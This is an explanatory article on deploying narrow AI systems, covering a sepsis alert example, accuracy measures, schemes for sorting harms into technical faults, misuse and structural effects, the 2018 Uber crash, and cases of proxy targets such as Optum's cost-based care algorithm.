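# Deploying narrow AI systems: technical faults, misuse and effects on society

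## What a narrow AI system is and what deploying one involves

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system is a product that uses AI for one kind of task, such as matching faces, predicting which patients will fall seriously ill, setting prices or steering a car. Deploying it means putting it into use in a real setting, where its output affects people. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the international standard for AI vocabulary, describes narrow AI as focused on defined tasks and a specific problem, and contrasts it with general AI, which handles a broad range of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a narrow system as one that performs one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess.

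A narrow system can still do serious damage. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) reviewed more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and concluded that a model's capabilities are so far only a weak guide to the risk of harm. Many of the cases involved single-purpose systems. The database depends on press coverage, so it is a poor measure of how common each kind of harm is, but it shows that such harm occurs.

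### A general model inside a narrow product

An AI system is built around a model, a program that turns an input, such as a set of blood results, into an output, such as a score. The system also includes everything that makes the model usable, including the screen, the links to other databases, and the filters on inputs and outputs. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system.

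An AI system can be narrower than the model it contains. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and a company can build a single-purpose product on a general model that another company trained. Many products in 2026 have this design, so "narrow" describes how the system is used, whatever kind of model is inside it.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested six AI models on the narrow job of picking out the urgent messages among 1,303 that patients had sent through its online portal. GPT-5, a general model, missed none of the 134 urgent ones, as Bruce reports in *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages* (2026). An assistant that Yuksel (2025) describes in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* is harder to classify. It runs on Qwen3-235B, a general language model, inside the patient-record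 software of a European university hospital, where 1,028 people used it over five months, mainly to find information and to help with documentation. One could reasonably call the assistant narrow, because all of this work concerns the patient record, or general, because it does more than one task.

The change has gone less far in medical devices that need a regulator's approval. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI, the kind that creates new text or images. Some authorised devices, however, were developed from general models. According to *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, a review by the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA cleared an Aidoc tool in December 2024 that flags scans with possible rib fractures, and Aidoc later announced that the tool came from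 its foundation model, a broad model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

Buyers have a harder time knowing what they are getting when a product contains a general model. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to check generative devices before release and monitor them afterwards. Its discussion paper is not yet policy, but according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it clearly states that the manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device and cannot substitute an evaluation of the foundation model. The agency also asked how manufacturers could notice and respond when an outside supplier updates the model. Evaluators of ordinary medical software test a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but the FDA paper, quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating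 GenAI devices*, warns that the range may be too large for this to be practical with generative devices.

### From training data to a patient

In a hypothetical example, a software company sells a hospital an alert system for sepsis, a disordered response to infection that can damage organs and kill. The company that builds the system is the developer, and the hospital that puts it to work is the deployer. The nurse who operates the system and sees its alerts is the user, and the patient who bears the results is the affected person. COMPOSER, a real system with a published record, does much the same job at the University of California San Diego (UCSD).

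Development begins with training data, the past cases from which a model learns. The developer gathers the records of earlier patients and notes which of them later developed sepsis. The hospital's own patients may not be among them, and its nurses have usually had no part in the work. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, used data on 515,720 patients from two US health systems to build and test COMPOSER. The developer then trains the model with a procedure that adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the known outcomes as closely as possible.

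Once the hospital has connected the model to its records, the model produces a score for each patient. COMPOSER calculates a new score every hour from the patient's age, sex, existing illnesses, medication, laboratory results, and vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure. Suppose a 70-year-old woman in the invented hospital scores 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Her score ranks her above a patient with 0.40, but it does not necessarily mean that she has a 64% chance of sepsis.

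The threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert or recommends an action. In the invented hospital it is 0.6. Developers often suggest a value, but the choice trades missed patients against false alarms, and both affect the hospital's nurses and patients. The deployer therefore has good reason to choose the threshold itself, with that trade-off in mind.

A narrow system can have more than one threshold and can use a general model for one step of its work. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a general language model, Mixtral 8x7B, to COMPOSER and gave the combined system two thresholds. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert at once. For a score between 0.5 and 0.75, where false alarms are common, the language model extracts signs and symptoms from the doctors' notes, and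 a separate calculation uses them to rank 19 possible conditions by likelihood. The system then raises an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The 70-year-old woman's score of 0.64 triggers an alert on the nurse's screen. The nurse then decides whether to call a doctor, check the patient again or dismiss the alert as another false alarm. A doctor who agrees with the alert may order blood tests and antibiotics. Until then, nothing has happened to the patient, who has probably never heard of the software. She may be treated some hours sooner, or she may receive antibiotics she did not need. If her score had been 0.55, no alert would have appeared, and her safety would have depended on somebody noticing her condition without one.

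Evidence about one part of this path may not apply to the rest. When UCSD connected the combined system to live data in two emergency departments in May 2024, it ran the system in silent mode, meaning the software generated alerts that staff did not see. This is a sensible way to check scores and thresholds without putting patients at risk, but it cannot show what nurses would do with the alerts or whether patients would fare better. On patient outcomes, the 2025 paper by Shashikumar and colleagues cites earlier work that linked the use of COMPOSER without the language model to a 17% relative reduction in hospital deaths from sepsis. The reduction came during a wider effort to improve care, so it is unclear how much of it the software produced.

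One organisation can hold several of the four roles. UCSD's researchers developed COMPOSER and its hospitals deployed it. Hoffmann imagines OpenAI building a customer-service chatbot on GPT-5 for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. Those customers are also affected persons, since a wrong answer about their cover can cost them money, whereas in the sepsis example the user and the affected person are different people. If a third firm had built the chatbot on OpenAI's model, that firm would be the product's developer and OpenAI would be the model's supplier.

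*Article 3* of the EU AI Act calls the developer a "provider". The term also covers an organisation that has someone else develop a system and then puts it into service under its own name, so a hospital that commissions its own alert may be both provider and deployer.

### What the system is for and how often it is right

The intended purpose is the use, setting and conditions that the developer specifies for the system. Under the EU AI Act, the specification includes sales materials and promotional statements as well as instructions and technical documents, so a sales brochure can widen the intended purpose. The conditions may be quite specific. The UCSD study, for example, covered adults in emergency departments, began its predictions two hours after the first assessment, and required at least one recent laboratory result and one recent vital sign. A children's ward would fall outside those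 conditions, but the software might still produce a plausible-looking score there.

Five terms help describe how often a system is right, with sepsis alerts as the example here. A false positive is an alert for a patient who does not have sepsis and does not go on to develop it. A false negative is a patient with sepsis whom the system does not flag. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the system flags. The base rate is how common sepsis is among the patients the system monitors. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

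None of these measures is enough on its own. GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 100% on the 134 urgent messages, but so would a program that marked every message urgent. COMPOSER without the language model had a sensitivity of 72.9% on past UCSD patients, but only 22.6% of its alerts were correct. The 72.9% also leaves out some misses, because the study included only patients whose score had passed 0.5 at least once.

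Adding the language model left sensitivity almost unchanged and raised the positive predictive value to 52.9%. The true improvement may be smaller because the study counted an alert for a patient with sepsis as correct if severe sepsis was anywhere in the top five conditions, but counted an alert for a patient without sepsis as false only if severe sepsis came first.

A false positive can still be a useful alert. Two doctors reviewed the charts of 50 patients whose alerts the study had counted as false, and agreed that 31 had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Both doctors co-wrote the study, so an independent review would carry more weight, but the finding is plausible because a patient can need attention without meeting the formal definition of sepsis.

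### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines harm as damage or loss to people, property or the environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, a definition the EU AI Act also uses.

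Suppose the invented alert gives misleadingly low scores to patients whose medication slows the heart. That weakness is a hazard from the day the hospital switches the system on. Harm occurs when such a patient develops sepsis, no alert appears, nobody notices in time and the patient's kidneys fail. The risk depends on how often this sequence would occur and how bad the result would be, and much of that depends on factors outside the model. A doctor who sees every patient each hour will catch most of the cases the software misses, but a miss can be fatal if the hospital has cut back those checks because it has the alert.

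This is the main reason one model can be safe in one setting and harmful in another. The mix of patients also matters. Among UCSD patients whose doctors already suspected an infection, 55.4% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct, against 22.6% across all patients in the study, although its sensitivity hardly differed. Sepsis is much more common among people with a suspected infection, so an alert about one of them is more likely to be right. Their doctors are also less likely to learn anything new from it, since they had already decided to order blood cultures and antibiotics. A hospital that compared the two groups on positive predictive value alone could therefore use the alert where it helps least.

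How much the software can do on its own also changes the risk. According to Covington, the FDA's discussion paper proposes rating a generative function on what it does, from giving information to acting by itself, and on how serious the consequences are if somebody relies on a wrong output. A sepsis score shown in a chart for a doctor to consider rates low on the first scale, but it would rate much higher if the same model's score automatically triggered an order for antibiotics.

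Developers can build in some protection against unfamiliar settings. COMPOSER marks a case as indeterminate when the patient's data differ too much from its training data, which is better than a confident guess. But a check on the data cannot detect that a ward is short of nurses or that its nurses have stopped trusting the alert. Harm can come from a technical fault, from misuse, or from a system that works as specified but is unsuited to the place where it is used. Only the deployer is well placed to see all of these.

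Responsibility for monitoring an AI system after release is not fully settled. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience this does not always happen. The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which would make it more important to settle who does the monitoring.

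Before releasing a system, a deployer must find out how often it is right about the people in the deployer's own setting, what staff will do with its output, and who could be harmed if the system or the staff make a mistake. After release, the deployer must check whether those answers still hold as the people, staff and software change, and find out what happened to the people the system was wrong about.

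## Telling technical faults from misuse and from effects on society

When a narrow system harms someone, the people responsible have to decide what to change based on how the harm happened. Better software will not stop someone from using it to hurt people, and stricter rules for users will not help if the software makes calculation errors. A deployer can ask four questions to distinguish most of the possible causes, whether the harm has already happened or the deployer wants to prevent it.

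| Question | What to do if the answer is yes | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system meet its specification? | Look at the setting, the users and the specification itself | Repair and retest the system, and correct the decisions it got wrong |
| Would a perfect version still have done the harm? | Change the system's goal or its setting, or withdraw it | Improve its accuracy, or limit it to cases it handles well |
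| Did someone use it outside its intended purpose? | For careless or convenient use, block unsuitable inputs and check on users; for malicious use, restrict access and add security | Ask whether the purpose was itself harmful |
| Would changing one person's behaviour have prevented it? | Train or supervise that person, then ask whether a replacement would do the same | Change the incentives, staffing or rules that everyone faces |

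It is worth asking all four even when one answer seems to settle the matter, because many harms have more than one cause.

An Arkansas state programme used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get. Hoffmann reports that the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and calculated the wrong result for more than 19% of the people in the programme. This was a technical fault, because correct software would have spared them. Repairing the code could only be part of the remedy, since people had already gone without care. They had complained about the decisions, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit made them inspect the software. A complaints procedure that led someone to check the calculations would probably have exposed the fault sooner.

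A system can also meet its specification and still do harm because the specification left something out. Starbucks used a scheduling algorithm to match staffing to predicted customer numbers. Workers' shifts changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely. A perfect forecast would not have helped them, because the software would still have moved their shifts to follow the customers. A rule fixing the schedule two weeks ahead would have helped, at some cost to the company. "Perfect" here means perfect at the task the developer set. If it meant harmless to everyone, the answer to the question would always be no.

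People who use a system outside its purpose may mean no harm. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites Las Vegas police documents showing that officers used unsuitable pictures in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches, presumably because those were the pictures they had. Software that rejected poor images would have prevented much of this. It would not have stopped the antisemitic groups that, in another of Hoffmann's cases, labelled photographs of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller" so that Google's image search would show them to anyone who typed the phrase. Because no such product exists, the search engine had no other pictures to show.

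Some AI systems cause harm when they work as designed and people use them as intended, because the intended purpose is itself harmful. Apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude pictures are an example. The main remedy is to prohibit such apps, since it would not be sensible to make them more accurate or to train their users better.

It can be harder to judge whether changing one person's behaviour would have helped. Doctors and pharmacists in the United States use NarxCare, a tool that scores each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Its maker says the score should only inform decisions, but many states require doctors to consult the tool before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. According to Hoffmann, doctors who fear losing their licences therefore rely heavily on the scores, and patients in real pain have trouble getting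 medicine. A braver doctor could help a few of these patients, but other doctors would still face the same pressure, so a lasting remedy has to change the rules on prescribing and surveillance.

### The schemes behind the questions

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed asking whether a risk would change much if one person behaved differently. Most writers at the time divided the risks of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which people use it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, so people respond by wanting a more careful engineer or trying to stop the culprit. They argued that the risk would often hardly change if either person behaved differently.

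They therefore added a structural perspective, which focuses on the surroundings and incentives that shape what people do. They compare it to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, instead of asking what set the avalanche off. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped a crisis become a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but on this account they contributed to the war without being misused or breaking down.

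Structure can matter in two ways. AI can change the surroundings people act in, for example by giving large companies an advantage that turns a competitive market into a monopoly. The surroundings can also affect how people build and use AI, as when a company skimps on safety because its rivals do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that such problems often need coordinated action, through regulation, liability or shared norms. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to faster rivals.

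Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), built a finer scheme from recorded cases. It counts a case as AI harm only if there is a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. It then sorts the events between deployment and injury into six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional:

- **Harm by design:** the developer builds the system to do harm.
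- **Misuse:** the user means harm, but the developer does not.
- **Attacks:** an outsider extracts information from the system, corrupts its output or stops it working.
- **AI failures:** the system makes errors, malfunctions, gets worse over time or produces biased output.
- **Failures of human oversight:** the people meant to check the output do not catch or correct its errors.
- **Integration harm:** a working system does unintended harm in its particular setting, as at Starbucks.

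"Misuse" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech because Hoffmann reserves it for malicious use, so it would not cover what the Las Vegas officers did. Integration harm is also narrower than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structure. Starbucks could have changed its schedules on its own, whereas no single company can undo a monopoly that technology has encouraged. Societal effects are harms like that monopoly, which arise across many people or organisations through changes in behaviour, incentives or markets.

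Raji and colleagues argue that people who worry about AI usually assume that it works. Someone who warns that criminals will misuse a product, or that a government will use it too effectively, has accepted the seller's account of what it can do. The paper cites a review of AI ethics guidelines which found that few of them considered that a system might not work as advertised. People can weigh the benefits of a working product against its drawbacks, but Raji and colleagues say the judgment is much simpler for a product that does not work, because it should not be on the market.

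To show how products fail, researchers started with more than 800 cases in a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. They kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology, and sorted the causes into four groups.

The most basic technical faults occur when software is given an impossible task. Software cannot read criminality from a face, because a face does not contain that information. Other tasks are impossible in practice. Predicting where crime will happen requires accurate records of where it has happened, but police records also reflect where officers patrol and which victims come forward.

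Engineering failures include bad design, bad implementation and missing safety features. Idaho, for example, built a formula for disability support from historical records after discarding two-thirds of them because of data errors. Failures after deployment appear when conditions change, somebody attacks the system or users do something its designers did not plan for. Communication failures occur when a seller overstates or misdescribes what the product can do. Amazon said police should set its face-matching software to report only matches with at least 95% or 99% confidence. But it had promoted the service with settings of 80% or 85%, and at least one police client said it did not know it had to change the default.

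The 283 cases cannot show what share of AI harm comes from failure, because Raji and colleagues selected only failures. Their broader argument is now weaker for language models but still strong for narrow products that sort or score people. In 2022 they thought that fears about malicious use of language models often rested on hype, though they accepted that the threats were credible. Hoffmann describes reports from Microsoft and OpenAI that state-sponsored hackers from four countries had since misused ChatGPT for phishing, and this kind of misuse depends on a model that works well. For a narrow product such as a fraud detector, a buyer should find out whether it detects fraud before planning safeguards against its abuse. Michigan's system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of cheating on unemployment benefits without anyone abusing it.

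### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

One death shows how the same event can fit several of these descriptions. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

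The crash looks at first like a fault in perception. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
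| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object and could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the operators said they often met people doing so.

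The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. It could not, so it sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

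The system's wrong classifications were errors, but the car reported no sensor or system failure, and the software met its specification when it withheld emergency braking, as Uber had designed it to. An investigator who looked only for malfunctions would have missed the braking rule. A perfect version of the system would very probably not have killed the pedestrian. When Uber simulated the crash with software from six months later, the car began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided her. Uber ran that test already knowing what had gone wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how the new software would handle a different surprise.

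The crash was also an oversight failure. The operator's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

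On that evidence, changing one person's behaviour would probably have prevented the death or made the injuries less severe. The danger would have remained, though, because another operator might well have done the same thing. People watch a machine less closely when it rarely fails, and this operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had also caught 18 other operators breaking its ban on phones, even though it seldom checked the recordings from the cameras inside its cars.

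Uber had also removed other protections. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to make notes, but then it gave both jobs to one person. It also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed the company's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and the woman's decision, possibly affected by drugs, to cross where she did.

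It is less certain whether commercial pressure lay behind Uber's choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that a jerky car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and that they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Their essay appeared nine months before the NTSB's report, which gives other reasons. Uber and Volvo told investigators that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Uber said that it delayed its own software's braking because of false alarms, and that using one operator per car let it put more test cars on the road. This fits with a company in a hurry, but it does not show that engineers feared for their jobs.

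Raji and colleagues describe missing safeguards and a poor safety culture as "probable causes" of the crash, but the NTSB used that term only for the operator's failure to watch. The difference may matter less than it seems, because all six of the NTSB's recommendations went to organisations: Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road safety agency and the association of state vehicle administrators. By the time the report came out, Uber had already changed the software, kept Volvo's brakes active, returned to two people per car, installed cameras that warn inattentive drivers and set up a safety department. Several of these changes might have saved the woman's life on their own, but a deployer who settled on a single cause would have had reason to make only one of them.

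### Whether "accident" excuses negligence

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, refused to call the crash an accident in a statement he added to the report. Accidents are unforeseeable, he wrote, and this crash was predictable and avoidable. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) makes the same objection more generally. He is writing about the risk that AI could cause human extinction, but his argument applies equally to a car or a hospital alert. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, which excuses people who ignored an obvious risk, while "misuse" suggests that someone intended the harm. Krueger thinks most of the danger comes from people between these two cases, who mean no harm but accept too much risk for their own benefit.

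Other AI safety researchers replied that the word "accident" does not have to excuse anyone. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the official inquiry into the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" sounds like an excuse, because it suggests that the problem lay in the situation and that no particular person or company did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that blaming developers would lead people to think developers only need to be more careful, when competition pushes them to be less careful.

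Both sides are right about how some people use the words. The simplest solution is to first describe what happened, then decide separately who was at fault. "Technical fault" means that a system did not do what its specification required, whether or not a careful developer would have found the problem.

A different objection is that intent comes in degrees. A reader of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, suggested borrowing five grades from law. In descending order, they are intent, knowledge that harm will follow as a side effect, recklessness (knowing that harm might follow), negligence (not knowing when one should have) and accident (when nobody could have expected the person to know).

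The invented sepsis alert, which gives misleadingly low scores to patients on heart-slowing medication, shows why the grades are useful. If the hospital's managers knew that it might miss such patients and cut back routine checks anyway, they were reckless. If they never asked the developer which patients it handles badly, they were negligent. If reasonable inquiry would not have revealed the weakness, the harm was an accident in the strict sense. The software and the injury are the same in all three cases, but the reckless managers may deserve a penalty, the negligent ones should be required to ask, and the unlucky ones need a better way to notice problems after release.

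Outsiders can rarely tell these cases apart, since they do not see what managers knew. Hoffmann recognises that intent is a spectrum and treats a case as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent. The rule is fair to individual companies, but it probably makes intentional harm look rarer than it is.

The most serious objection to any sorting scheme is that most cases have several causes. The *Clarifications* post responds that structure is a way of looking at a risk, not a separate category from accidents and misuse. On this view it makes no sense to ask what percentage of risk is structural, because incentives also help explain many accidents and much misuse. Hoffmann likewise allows several mechanisms to contribute to one incident. For instance, an attacker may break into a system to misuse it, or a model may perform badly while its supervisors fail to notice.

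This is a good reason to apply the labels to causes instead of whole events. In the Uber crash, the misclassification was a technical fault and the failure to watch the road was a lapse in oversight, and each needed its own repair. The labels help show who has to act. As Hoffmann says of harm by design and misuse, the victim may see no difference, but the remedy has to reach the developer for harm by design and the user for misuse.

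### How often each kind of harm occurs

Records of past incidents help somewhat in judging which harms are likely. The AI Incident Database, which opened in November 2020, had collected more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses by October 2025. Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 by mechanism. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, far more than any other mechanism. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an existing system or built one to do harm. Most cases in the sample were unintentional.

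By contrast, the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which sorts reports from the same database, classifies about half of the incidents as intentional. The share it attributes to a lack of capability has been falling.

The two results may be closer than they look. The 48 unresolved cases all involve intentional harm, whether through misuse or by design. They make up 24% of Hoffmann's sample, before adding the intentional cases in which the mechanism was clear. Hoffmann also treats doubtful cases as unintentional, which lowers the count of intentional cases. The categories differ too, because Hoffmann's "AI failure" includes bias and declining performance as well as inability to do the task. An incident can also count towards more than one of Hoffmann's mechanisms, so the 89 failures may overlap with the counts for other mechanisms.

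Technical failures can make up a falling share of incidents even as their number rises. If a database gained 40 failures among 100 new incidents in one year and 60 among 200 in the next, the share would drop from 40% to 30% while the number rose by half. Growth in reports of fraud and fake images could produce this pattern even if no narrow system became more reliable.

Someone deploying a narrow system should also be careful with the figure of one half because Hoffmann found that misuse in the database more often involves general-purpose models, which can write a phishing message as easily as a letter. A sepsis alert is much less useful to a criminal. For a product like that, technical faults and oversight failures deserve more attention than the overall figures suggest. Other narrow systems are obvious targets for abuse, such as search engines and systems that remove posts after user complaints.

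The counts also depend on who does the sorting, because careful readers can classify the same case differently. In a British visa scandal, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat English tests for others. The software marked 97% of the British tests as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a test invalid, and they did so for 58% of 58,459 tests. The government then began cancelling visas. Hoffmann classifies the case as a failure of human oversight, because the reviewers should have noticed that a 97% rate was absurd. Raji and colleagues classify it as bad design, because the process put far more effort into catching cheats than into protecting people who had not cheated.

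Both readings are reasonable, since each picks out a different step in the same sequence of events. But if each case can have only one label, the totals depend on who assigns it. The published schemes also provide little evidence of whether independent readers agree. Hoffmann's figures are one author's analysis, and Raji and colleagues merged and revised their labels in meetings, which doesn't show how often they would have agreed separately. Small differences between categories therefore mean little. The lead of failures over other mechanisms is more reliable, because many cases would have to be relabelled to reverse it.

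These records would not give probabilities even if every incident were sorted correctly. The database has at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after faulty face matches, but nobody can calculate the risk that a search leads to a wrongful arrest without knowing how many searches police carried out. Counting incidents is also a poor way to measure harm, because one entry may describe a single injury or a programme that wronged thousands of people.

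A deeper limitation is that the database relies on journalists, who tend to report what is striking or already under debate. Hoffmann suspects that it underrepresents integration harm as a result. A fatal crash is easy to report because it has a time, a place and a victim. But a worker whose hours keep changing may blame the manager rather than the scheduling software, and a patient whose doctor has become more cautious may never hear of the score that caused the change. Often the harm is visible only in a large set of cases. An analysis of more than 18,000 people by the news organisation ProPublica found that a program used in American courts wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones. Harm can also take years to document. Chicago police introduced gunshot detectors in 2016, but an evaluation which found that they had slowed the police response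 to emergency calls appeared only in 2024.

Some harms never become incidents. Hoffmann excludes the effects of AI on education, personal relationships and energy use because they rarely occur as separate events. The rise of a monopoly would be just as hard to record. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore almost no evidence that a system is safe for society. Hoffmann wants governments to make incident reporting mandatory, which would supply missing facts about the systems involved and might settle many of the 48 unresolved cases. It would reveal much less about harm that nobody recognises as an incident. Detecting that harm requires measuring conditions before a system is introduced and comparing them with conditions afterwards.

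## Checking that the system has the right task

Someone has to decide what a system should predict or optimise before anyone can test its accuracy. A mistake in that decision is easy to miss later, because a system can do the wrong task very well and pass every accuracy test.

Often nobody can measure what the deployer cares about, so the developer trains the model to predict something already in the records. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls what the deployer cares about the construct and the recorded substitute the target. For example, courts want to know who will commit a crime, but they only have records of who was arrested. The match between arrests and crimes limits how well the model can predict crime.

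### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments, and use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Wang and colleagues identify it as Optum's ImpactPro. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically put forward patients who scored in the top 3%. It referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

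The model used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. The researchers had scores, costs and health records for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare the scores with actual costs and with how ill the patients were.

The score predicted cost almost equally well for black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But the score was a very poor measure of need. At the cut-off for automatic selection, black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost had to understate how ill black patients were. All the patients had insurance, but people with insurance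 can still lack transport, time off work or trust in doctors.

To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The black share of the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swap relied on health records from the year the model was meant to predict, so a real model would probably produce a smaller increase. A second experiment gives a better idea of what a deployer could expect. The researchers trained three new models that differed only in their target, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

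| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of black patients in the selected group, but that group then accounted for about a quarter less of the spending. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might not accept that, so a hospital has to be clear about its purpose first.

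Optum repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the company still called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals were meant to use the cost model alongside other information, especially the doctor's expertise.

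The study's data suggest that doctors did not correct much of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. The simulation left out some administrative reasons for enrolling a patient, but the gap is large. Ordinary product comparisons would not have exposed the problem. The Society of Actuaries, for example, judged the accuracy of ten leading products of this kind by how well they predicted cost.

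### What Starbucks left out and what Michigan assumed

A goal can also be incomplete. Starbucks's scheduling software, for example, gave no weight to workers' need for stable hours. Suppose one schedule gives a barista 23 hours every week, and another gives her 12 hours one week and 34 the next. Software that scores only how well staffing matches expected customers will choose the unstable schedule whenever it fits the forecast slightly better.

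The developer could add a penalty for changing people's hours, or a firm limit such as the two-week rule mentioned earlier. A firm limit is easier for workers to check and harder for a manager to trade away in a busy month. People have to decide how much stability is worth, and the workers should have a say.

Michigan's unemployment benefits system, MiDAS, wrongly treated discrepancies in records as fraud. A discrepancy is a good reason to review a claim, but fraud also requires an intention to deceive, which does not appear in a wage record. For example, a woman might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose her job and truthfully report no earnings after that. If her employer reports only the quarterly total and the software spreads it evenly across the quarter, she appears to have earned $500 a week while claiming benefits, even though both records are correct.

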